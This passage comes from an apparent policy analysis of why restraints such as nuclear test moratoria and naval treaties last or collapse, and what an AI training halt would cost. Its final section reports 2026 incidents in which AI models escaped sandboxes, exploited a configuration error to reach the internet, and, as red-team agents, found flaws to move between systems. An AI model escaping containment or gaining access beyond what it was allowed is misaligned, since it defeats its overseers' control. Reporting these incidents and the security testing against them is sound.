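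The Soviet Union had a different reason to care about the number, because inspectors who could find a hidden test might find other secrets too. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". According to the JFK Library, his government had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. Soviet fears of spying had some basis. Eisenhower wanted to get "qualified observers" into the country, and the CIA listed a more open Soviet society among the benefits of a test ban. The West's original plan would have needed around 10,000 people to staff the control posts, more than twice the staff of the United Nations Secretariat.

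Much of this argument rested on a mistake. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and it kept the work so secret that the error took years to come out. In 1960 American officials expected about 100 unidentified shocks above magnitude 4.75 a year, and they arrived at 20 inspections by taking a fifth of that estimate. Jacobson and Stein report that research under Project Vela, a US programme on detecting tests, later cut the estimate to between 10 and 15. The same formula would then have given two or three inspections, so the three that the Soviet Union offered in July 1960 would have been about right.

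Nobody knew this in 1960, and the correction would not have resolved every objection. A test in a large cavity could still have produced a shock below magnitude 4.75, where the proposed treaty required no inspections. But the gap between three and twenty inspections looked much wider than the evidence justified.

### The Soviet head start

Experts estimated that the Soviet tests of autumn 1961 took at least six months to prepare, and probably a year or more. Jacobson and Stein conclude that preparations must have begun by March 1961, when Kennedy's negotiators presented their new proposals, and possibly soon after the failed summit of May 1960. They add that Khrushchev could have put off the final decision until shortly before the first explosion.

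Kennedy chose not to prepare a large test series of his own. He reasoned that the United States couldn't keep such preparations secret, and that other countries would take them as proof that he had already decided to test. He would then suffer the political damage of resuming without having run any tests. His representatives offered to let Soviet or neutral experts examine the American test sites if the Soviet Union allowed the same. Soviet officials called the idea impractical.

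The Soviet Union resumed testing on a much larger scale than the United States. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at more than 50 megatons. Kennedy wanted his first test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, which was at least 100 kilotons, but the American test yielded only 2.6 kilotons. The underground series that followed was small and had poor instruments. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

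American sensors detected the first Soviet explosion almost immediately, but the preparations had gone undetected for six months or more. The Soviet Union gained most of a year in which only it could test large weapons, but it did not gain a decisive lead. In December 1961 American and British experts agreed that the United States was still ahead overall, but that the Soviet Union could overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. The United States therefore had time to respond.

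### Why the Soviet Union broke the moratorium

Secret cheating did not end the moratorium. In April 1961 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union had probably not tested, because discovery would have done it too much political damage. That summer a panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, reported to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have tested secretly, but that there was no evidence whether it had. Both sides did stray from the moratorium in minor ways. The Soviet Union tested twice in November 1958, after the deadline. In October 1959 Eisenhower approved a series of secret experiments, each with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT. McDonnell thinks these at least violated the spirit of the moratorium.

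The verification dispute contributed to the collapse by blocking a treaty. If the Paris summit had settled the number of inspections in May 1960, the two sides might have signed an agreement before Soviet preparations began. Breaking it would have been more serious than withdrawing a conditional promise. McDonnell gives this explanation a lot of weight, arguing that both governments lost interest in a long-term ban as cheating came to seem easier to hide, and focused instead on the short-term contest over who would be blamed.

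The dispute over inspections doesn't fully explain the collapse, because the Soviet Union also rejected a ban that required none. Each side favored a ban most when it had recently finished testing. On 3 September 1961, Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an atmospheric ban that would have relied on each country's own instruments. Khrushchev rejected it on 9 September, while his tests were under way. In late November, when most of them were over, his government proposed a very similar ban, together with an unverified pause in underground testing. The Americans and the British then refused, largely because they wanted to be free to run their own tests. The Soviet halt of March 1958 had also come just after a test series.

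This pattern suggests that military demand was the stronger cause. The moratorium halted testing while the United States was ahead. By late 1961 the United States had carried out close to 200 tests, while a Soviet diplomat put his own country's total at 70. In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev told an American envoy that Soviet scientists and military leaders were urging him to test a 100-megaton bomb. The American ambassador in Moscow thought the Soviet Union also wanted more sophisticated warheads that used less nuclear material.

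Given all this, it's puzzling that Moscow proposed the halt. It may have wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, as State Department analysts suspected in 1958. If so, the French test removed part of the halt's benefit to Moscow.

The American weapons laboratories, the Atomic Energy Commission and the military pressed for tests throughout the moratorium. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked Kennedy to resume testing if there was no agreement within 60 days. By July a Gallup poll found that the public favoured resuming by two to one. Still, neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy resumed testing before the Soviet Union did. American opponents made a treaty harder to get by publicising every doubt about whether tests could be detected and making Senate approval uncertain, but they did not break the moratorium. Their Soviet counterparts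 may have had more success. Burr and Montford write that Khrushchev was also under pressure from his military, though his own remark about that pressure is weak evidence because it also gave him an excuse.

In its announcement, the Soviet government blamed the French tests and the tension over Germany and Berlin. Preparations for testing were already well advanced by the time of the Vienna meeting, so the confrontation of summer 1961 came too late to have prompted them. The longer dispute may have played a part, since Khrushchev had been threatening West Berlin on and off since 1958. The summer crisis probably influenced the date of the tests more than the decision to prepare for them. American officials suspected that Khrushchev wanted to intimidate the West while he was pressing it over Berlin, and the military build-up on both sides that summer made restraint less valuable to him.

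Because no binding agreement existed, Khrushchev could act on these motives with few consequences. He had no withdrawal procedure to follow and gave two days' notice. The political backlash was also milder than American intelligence had expected secret tests to provoke. Leaders of non-aligned countries, who were meeting in Belgrade when the tests began, regretted the Soviet decision but criticised the United States almost as much. On 27 October the United Nations General Assembly asked the Soviet Union not to explode its giant bomb, but the Soviet Union exploded it three days later.

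### The treaty of 1963

The three governments eventually got a treaty by leaving out the tests they couldn't agree on how to verify. Senator Albert Gore had suggested a halt to atmospheric tests alone in November 1958, arguing that existing instruments could detect them. Eisenhower proposed something similar in April 1959, and Khrushchev called it deceptive. In August 1962 the Americans and the British proposed two draft treaties, one covering all tests and the other exempting those underground, but the Soviet Union rejected both.

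The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the two powers close to nuclear war, gave their leaders a reason to try again. In December Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspections on Soviet soil and offered two or three a year. The Americans first wanted to know what inspectors would be allowed to do during a visit, hoping that generous terms might persuade the Senate to accept fewer inspections. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss this until the two sides agreed on the number, and the talks failed again.

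In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev then agreed to exempt underground tests. Negotiations began in mid-July and took less than two weeks, because most of the drafting had been done the year before. The three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

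The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country that carries them out. It has no inspectors or international control posts, and each party monitors the others with its own instruments. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty only after the White House met their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring.

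The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, which ended most of the fallout that had prompted the protests. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford argue that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The United States continued underground testing until 1992.

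## What separates restraints that last from restraints that collapse?

A restraint tends to last when every party that could wreck it expects to do better by complying. The whaling moratorium has met that condition for decades. The 1958 test moratorium stopped meeting that condition within three years, when the Soviet Union no longer expected to do better by complying. A simple model shows how the five factors combine to produce this difference. The model can't explain why a restraint continues after it has served its purpose, because that depends on who has the votes to change it.

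### When breaking a promise pays

Game theorists treat a restraint as a repeated game, in which the same parties repeatedly decide whether to comply. Suppose they decide once a month. While everyone complies, a party earns *c* a month, after subtracting its compliance cost. If it breaks the restraint, it earns more, *g* a month, for the *L* months of the detection lag. The restraint then ends for everyone, and the party earns only *d* a month, less than *c*.

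The discount factor, δ, is the value of a payoff next month as a fraction of the value of the same payoff now. It is below 1 because parties are impatient and because the arrangement might end for an unrelated reason before then.

A party that complies forever earns *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − δ). A party that breaks the restraint earns *g* for the first *L* months and *d* from then on. Comparing the two totals and multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives the condition for complying:

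c ≥ (1 − δ^L)g + δ^L d

The right-hand side is a weighted average of *g* and *d*, and a longer lag puts more of the weight on *g*. Rearranging the condition gives the longest lag at which the party still complies:

L ≤ ln[(g − c)/(g − d)] / ln δ

Take δ = 0.95, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1. If a breach earns 6 a month, (g − c)/(g − d) is 3/5, and the restraint survives a lag of about 10 months. If a breach earns 21 a month, the fraction is 18/20, and the restraint survives a lag of only about 2 months. These numbers are invented, but they show how much each part of the condition matters:

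| Change from the starting case | Longest lag the restraint survives |
|---|---|
| None (g = 6, c = 3, d = 1, δ = 0.95) | 10.0 months |
| Bigger gain from a breach (g = 21) | 2.1 months |
| Higher compliance cost (c = 2) | 4.4 months |
| Less to lose when the restraint ends (d = 2) | 5.6 months |
| Less patience (δ = 0.90) | 4.8 months |

If *c* falls below *d*, even instant detection won't help, because the party would rather have no restraint at all. The Soviet Union may have been in that position by 1961. It announced its tests two days in advance, so it evidently wasn't counting on hiding the explosions.

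McDonnell reached similar conclusions by studying the test moratorium alongside two other Cold War episodes, one a success and one a failure. He found that rivals cooperate longer when leaders think years ahead, when cheating is hard to hide, and when neither side expects to gain on the other. The first two conditions correspond to δ and *L*. The model can include the third only if payoffs measure a party's position relative to its rival, so that a country can lose from a restraint that saves it money.

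### Where the model fails

In the model, a party loses its advantage once the others respond, but some gains are permanent. Suppose the party keeps an advantage worth *w* per month after the restraint ends. Then *w* replaces *d* in the condition, and if *w* is greater than *c*, the party gains from a breach even if the others respond after one month. The others can deter a breach only by acting before the breakout time, while they can still deny the party the advantage.

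The model also assumes that the parties understand each other. In 1960 American officials used an inflated count of Soviet earthquakes, which made cheating look easier to hide than it was. A party might also see a breach where there was none. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that a false alarm ends the restraint, its chance of lasting three years is 0.98³⁶, or a little under half, even if everyone complies.

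Governments also do not always respond when they detect a breach. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, claims that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The claim is sweeping and the think tank is hostile to arms control, but Eisenhower did let two late Soviet tests pass in November 1958. Such tolerance makes *L* longer however good the sensors are. It also keeps a minor breach or a false alarm from ending a restraint that both sides still want.

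Finally, the model treats each country as a single decision-maker. A restraint may benefit a country but cut its weapons laboratories' budgets, and a new leader may value the same restraint differently. A change of leader can help a restraint as well as hurt it. According to New Books Network, political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in her book *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

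### Why a restraint can outlast its purpose

In the repeated game, parties abandon a restraint once they would be better off without it, so we need a second model, about voting, to explain ossification.

Suppose a share *s* of the parties wants to keep the restraint, and any decision needs a share *q* of the votes. If the restraint continues by default, its opponents need *q* to end it, so it survives whenever *s* is greater than 1 − *q*. If it lapses by default, its supporters need *q* to renew it, so it survives only when *s* is at least *q*.

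When decisions need a three-quarters majority, just over 25 per cent of the votes can preserve a restraint that continues by default, but renewing one that lapses takes 75 per cent. If support falls between those figures, the default decides the outcome, as it did for the whaling ban in 2018. If decisions must be unanimous, a single party can block the repeal of a continuing restraint or the renewal of one that is about to lapse.

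Treaties often continue by default. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all consent. If a treaty doesn't mention termination or withdrawal, a party generally can't leave unless the drafters meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to. Finke also surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its goal. Their exit terms mostly covered a state that wanted to leave before then.

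A blocking minority can prevent a rule's repeal but can't make anyone obey it. When Japan left the whaling commission in 2019, the other members had no reason to start whaling in response. If Japan had gained a military advantage by leaving, they would have had to follow, and the ban would have collapsed. A restraint therefore lasts when enough parties block its repeal and nobody who wants to leave can do the others much harm by going. No minority could have blocked Khrushchev from resuming nuclear tests in 1961, because there was no common rule to vote on.

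### Inspections that reveal too much

Parties can shorten the detection lag by agreeing to inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they seldom do, even though both sides would save a lot of money by not arming, because inspectors may learn more than whether the other side is cheating. Inspectors looking for banned weapons at a military base, for example, could also learn how best to attack it.

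They model two countries, one of which may arm while the other watches. In what they call a closed deal, the watching country relies on its own spies and satellites. In an open deal, the other country also admits inspectors, allows overflights or hands over information. If τ is the chance of detecting an attempt to cheat, an open deal has to satisfy two limits:

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

Inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating. The likelihood needed rises when a country could arm quickly or would gain a lot by doing so. But inspections must not reveal so much that the inspected country's rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected country can safely allow, no level of inspection works, even though both countries would prefer a deal to an arms race.

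The severity of this trade-off depends partly on what the parties want to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and happens at a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small-scale, could happen at many military bases, and is easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would need far more access. The trade-off also depends on what else is at the site. A country with a free press and privately owned plants has less to hide from inspectors than one whose army runs the plants.

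Civilian uses also make restraint harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that governments don't want to give up the valuable civilian ones.

Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching country would notice a breach at once and be no worse off than if it had never made a deal. In the repeated game, by contrast, a large enough gain from a breach always defeats the restraint. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman let the watching country make concessions in return for compliance, which amounts to raising *c*.

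Their historical evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They argue that Iraq did so because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

The nuclear test talks fit the theory fairly well, since they ended in a closed deal, the 1963 treaty. But the trade-off can't have been the whole problem, because Khrushchev had turned down a ban without inspectors in 1961. Coe and Vaynman are better at explaining why governments fail to agree on restraints than why they abandon them.

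### Nuclear testing since 1992

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. Russia had already stopped. France and China finished their last tests in 1996, and India and Pakistan theirs in 1998. Only North Korea has tested since. This restraint has lasted more than ten times as long as the 1958–1961 moratorium, although it too depends largely on national promises.

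The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has existed since 1996 but isn't in force. Before it can take effect, 44 named countries must ratify it. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 35 so far. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Countries give up much less by not testing nuclear weapons than they did in 1961. Since 1993, the United States has used a programme called stockpile stewardship to maintain confidence in its warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The head of the agency that looks after them said in 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to test. The United States has carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks*,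 and it can still use what it learned from them.

The United States would also gain little by testing first. Experts told Defense News that other countries would follow an American test and get a chance to catch up (Losey 2025, *Experts*). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, likewise warns that Russian and Chinese tests could undermine the US advantage.

That explains American restraint better than Chinese restraint. China has tested only about 45 times, so it presumably has more to learn from further tests. It may be holding back because it expects the United States to respond, or because it doesn't want the blame for ending a norm that most of the world supports.

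Monitoring has improved too. Robert Floyd, who leads the organisation preparing to run the test-ban treaty, told Kommersant that more than 90 per cent of its planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories were ready. Russia still runs the 32 on its territory and sends their data to Vienna. But inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force, and very small tests remain hard to detect. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) describes long-standing suspicions among the United States, Russia and China that one or more of them has carried out such tests.

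On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered officials to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". It wasn't clear whether he meant large underground explosions or ones too small for seismographs to pick up. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. He alleged that China had muffled the explosion by decoupling, the method Albert Latter worked out in 1959. The test-ban organisation replied that it had detected no explosion that day. American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves, according to Sama News, a Palestinian outlet relaying a New York Times report.

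According to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026), DiNanno told senators in March that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He didn't rule out underground explosions and argued that alleged Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". If enough officials believe this, the restraint on testing is in danger whether or not the alleged tests took place.

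On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada. The National Nuclear Security Administration described it as an experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* adds that the agency particularly wanted to learn to recognise decoupled tests.

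Three weeks later, Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Comănescu (2026) reports in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* that in mid-November a Russian envoy urged the nuclear powers to keep to their voluntary moratoria and warned that Russia would respond proportionately to any test. A few days later, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

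More than a year after Trump's order, the moratorium was still holding. One reason may be that the United States can't resume testing quickly. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 41* puts the preparation time at six to ten months for a simple test and 24 to 36 months for a full one. Kennedy took two weeks to carry out his first test in 1961, though it was a small one, and decades without testing have since lengthened the preparation. The delay gives opponents time to organise. The American Institute of Physics's science-policy news service reports that, soon after the order, a Nevada congresswoman introduced a bill to prohibit explosive tests.

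### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and called the result recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second combined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, with DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows researchers complied.

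The letter also proposed an international meeting, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and later loosened them as fears faded.

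The pause on recombinant DNA experiments delayed researchers by a few months. Scientists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal the breach to get credit. Several of the people who called for the pause were leaders in the field with a lot to gain from the experiments. The temptation to break the rules grew once companies saw money in the technique. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH hadn't yet certified.

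The second pause covered gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous or contagious to study it. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. NIH later exempted about half of the roughly twenty projects affected.

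The White House announced the pause as a time to assess the risks and write a new policy. In January 2017 it said that a government department could lift the pause once it had adopted a suitable process for reviewing proposals. The health department adopted one that December, and NIH began funding the research again. Critics still doubt that the reviews were strict enough, so the pause's orderly end doesn't prove that funding resumed at the right time.

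The repeated game barely applies to this second pause, because one government controlled the funding and could see what its grantees proposed. Laboratories with private or foreign funding were free to continue.

Both pauses ended when people adopted rules for doing the work more safely, and nobody had to prove that it was harmless. The whaling commission had a similar plan, but many of the governments whose votes it needed opposed resuming whaling on any terms. Most of the scientists at Asilomar, by contrast, wanted to get back to work.

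### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited their battleships and battlecruisers. The American, British and Japanese totals were in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The five powers agreed to scrap or cancel dozens of these ships and, with a few exceptions, to build no new ones for ten years.

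The interwar treaty limiting capital ships had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that these ships were the only major weapons the powers could limit in that period because espionage was enough to verify compliance. A battleship also took years to build, so rivals would probably learn of a breach long before the ship could fight. Attempts to limit armies and air forces failed. France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, and Britain resisted them because they might reveal its own military weaknesses.

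The treaty didn't limit the number of large cruisers, so governments evaded its spirit by building them. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit those too, and extended the break in battleship building to the end of 1936.

Many Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio from the start because they thought the treaty condemned Japan to permanent inferiority. Officers who accepted it thought Japan couldn't win a building race against the much richer United States. In the early 1930s the treaty's opponents gained control of the navy, while Japan's conquest of Manchuria put it at odds with the other powers.

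The treaty would continue after 1936 unless any one party gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934. It then built the *Yamato*, a battleship far above the treaty's 35,000-ton limit. American intelligence underestimated the ship for years, since spies could count battleships more reliably than they could measure them.

### Comparing the six cases

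The ratings below are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

| Case | Compliance cost | Verifiability | Security stakes | Payoff from defection | Domestic coalitions | Default rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling ban, 1986– | Low for most | High | Low | Low | Most favour the ban | Continues; three-quarters vote to change | In force; arguably ossified, with some evasion |
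| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | High for the Soviet Union | High in the air, low underground | High | High | Laboratories and military opposed | Each party free to resume | Unravelled |
| Nuclear tests, 1992– | Low for the United States, unclear for China | High except for very small tests | High | Fairly low | Divided | National promises; treaty not in force | Holding |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Low | Fairly high | Low | Moderate | Leading scientists in favour | Review at a planned meeting | Lifted on purpose |
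| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | High for a few laboratories | High for funded work | Moderate | Low | Scientists divided | Continues until new policy | Lifted on purpose |
| Capital ships, 1922–36 | Low at first, then high for Japan | High for numbers, lower for size | High | Low at first, then high | Treasuries in favour, navies divided | Continues; one party can end it for all | Unravelled after nearly 15 years |

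The best predictors of collapse are how much a country loses by complying and how much it gains by defecting, relative to a rival. Both restraints that collapsed did so because a major power thought they were keeping it in second place. The Soviet Union had carried out far fewer tests than the United States before the 1958–1961 moratorium, and Japan had accepted three battleships for every five American ones under the Washington Naval Treaty. The testing halt that began in 1992 fits this pattern less well, because China is also far behind in tests and hasn't resumed.

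The default rule predicts how a restraint ends once the parties disagree about it. The whaling ban and the naval treaty both continued by default, but Japan could end the treaty alone. The government that imposed the gain-of-function pause could also lift it, so the pause didn't become permanent even though it had no expiry date.

Verifiability is a better guide to what governments will agree to limit than to when a restraint will collapse. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing openly, and Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, so neither relied on secrecy. But the exemption for underground tests in 1963 and the failure to limit armies between the wars both suggest that verifiability affects what governments agree to. Comparing only restraints that took effect will therefore understate its importance, because the comparison leaves out those that governments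 never agreed to for lack of verification.

A restraint can last even when security stakes are high, since nuclear testing has stopped for decades and the naval limits lasted for nearly 15 years. But high stakes mean that a change in the balance between rivals can quickly make compliance look dangerous. Domestic coalitions are the hardest factor to judge. In Japan, control of the navy changed before the country decided to abandon the limits, but every case had both supporters and opponents of restraint, and it is easy to conclude in hindsight that the winners were stronger.

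Six cases can't settle which factor matters most. Five factors that are each either high or low can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover only a few. None of them combines low security stakes with a high payoff from defection, so we can't tell whether high stakes or a high payoff makes restraints collapse. The cases are also famous ones that people chose because they seemed instructive, and a random sample of moratoria might look quite different. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay on comparisons between nuclear technology and AI, the historian Röhrlich concludes that history offers lessons but no blueprints. She adds that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

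Two of the six restraints are still running, so their outcomes could change. The Washington treaty would have looked like one of the successes in 1930, when three of the naval powers had just extended their limits to cruisers, but Japan gave notice to end it four years later.

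## What would an AI halt cost, and who would defend or fight it?

A halt of a few weeks would cost AI companies little, because they could keep selling their existing models, but a ten-year halt would destroy much of what investors have paid for. The leading companies have ordered computing power on the assumption that their models will keep improving. Several of them now say they want to slow down, but mostly on terms that would also bind their rivals.

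### What a halt would leave running

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it reported taking in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. These customers pay for finished models, so a halt on training would leave this income in place.

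Anthropic's largest expense was computing power, at $8.95 billion. That covers both training new models and running existing ones for customers. The company made an operating loss of $693 million over the six months, which implies about $8 billion of other costs. The effect of a halt on that result depends on how much of the computing bill it would save:

operating result = R − O − (1 − t)K

Here R is revenue, O is other costs, K is the computing bill and t is the share of the bill saved. If half the bill had gone on new models and Anthropic could have stopped paying that half, its loss would have become a profit of about $3.8 billion, and revenue could have fallen by 27 per cent before the halt left the company worse off. The half is invented, but any saving moves the result in the same direction.

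Anthropic couldn't just stop paying, though, because it has promised to buy computing power for years ahead. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its commitments at $441 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion for computing alone. Revenue in the April–June quarter was $11.6 billion. At that rate, the lower figure equals about nine and a half years of revenue and the higher one about 17.

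These commitments would hardly matter in a six-week halt, because the chips have other uses. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026 OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. During a halt, it could use its training chips to serve customers like these. The company would lose some time, and perhaps part of its lead if its rivals kept training.

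Over ten years, the losses would differ because companies below the limit could still train models up to it. The best permitted models would become harder to tell apart, and their prices would probably fall. Demand for existing models might grow for years as more businesses adopted them, keeping many data centres busy, but it would have to grow a great deal to pay for commitments on the scale of Anthropic's.

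Shareholders would suffer most. Shortly before its listing, some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. That is 32 times its annualized April–June revenue, which makes sense only if the company keeps growing very fast. A long halt would rule out what Mowshowitz describes as Anthropic's core business plan, which is to have AI do more and more of the research that improves AI. He says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

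A halt would also hurt the developers' investors, suppliers and lenders. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, and both they and Microsoft sell it computing power. In the autumn of 2026, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion from investors, and SpaceX had a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. Lenders have financed much of the boom, so they would bear some of the losses.

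A halt would also hurt everyone who would have benefited from better models. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a ten-year halt could lead to a great many deaths that better models would have prevented. Existing models would still help with research, as when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed more efficient quantum circuits in 2026. How much a halt would delay cures depends on how far today's models fall short of what medicine needs, which nobody knows.

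### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Frontier training | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
| What went on | Safety work, existing products | Security testing, existing products | Smaller research projects, existing products |
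| Stated reason | Security and alignment concerns | A model had gained internet access | A higher standard of safety; no incident |
| Length | About two weeks, longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Cost reported | No figure | "Competitive cost", no figure | Loss of time against rivals, no figure |

The August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was running in. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. Harrison Dupré (2026) adds in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was slowing releases as well as development. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks and that it had delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. By 11 September the company had launched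 a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and was struggling to meet demand for it.

Later that month a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses during an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the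 evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI has since used the September pause to argue for common rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

Anthropic's delay is the longest of the three. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November, or later if safety work had not progressed enough. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving model abilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for some of the lost time.

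He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, stopping for six weeks now would lose as much progress as stopping for 12 weeks would have then, at least on the work that actually stops.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Investors could also have known already, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic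 alone decides when it has done enough to start. Tech Trenches still accepts that some training run was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic's experience in 2022 gives an idea of what restraint can cost. That summer it finished training its first Claude and chose to keep testing it instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off the AI boom. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The loss was that large because OpenAI did not wait too, and a halt that bound both companies would have avoided most of it.

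We can learn little from the pauses of 2026 about a long compulsory halt, because each company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. A company that can choose will stop when it can afford to, but a capability trigger could force it to stop in the middle of its most expensive training run. No pause lasted long enough to make a company abandon data centres or lose its researchers to other fields.

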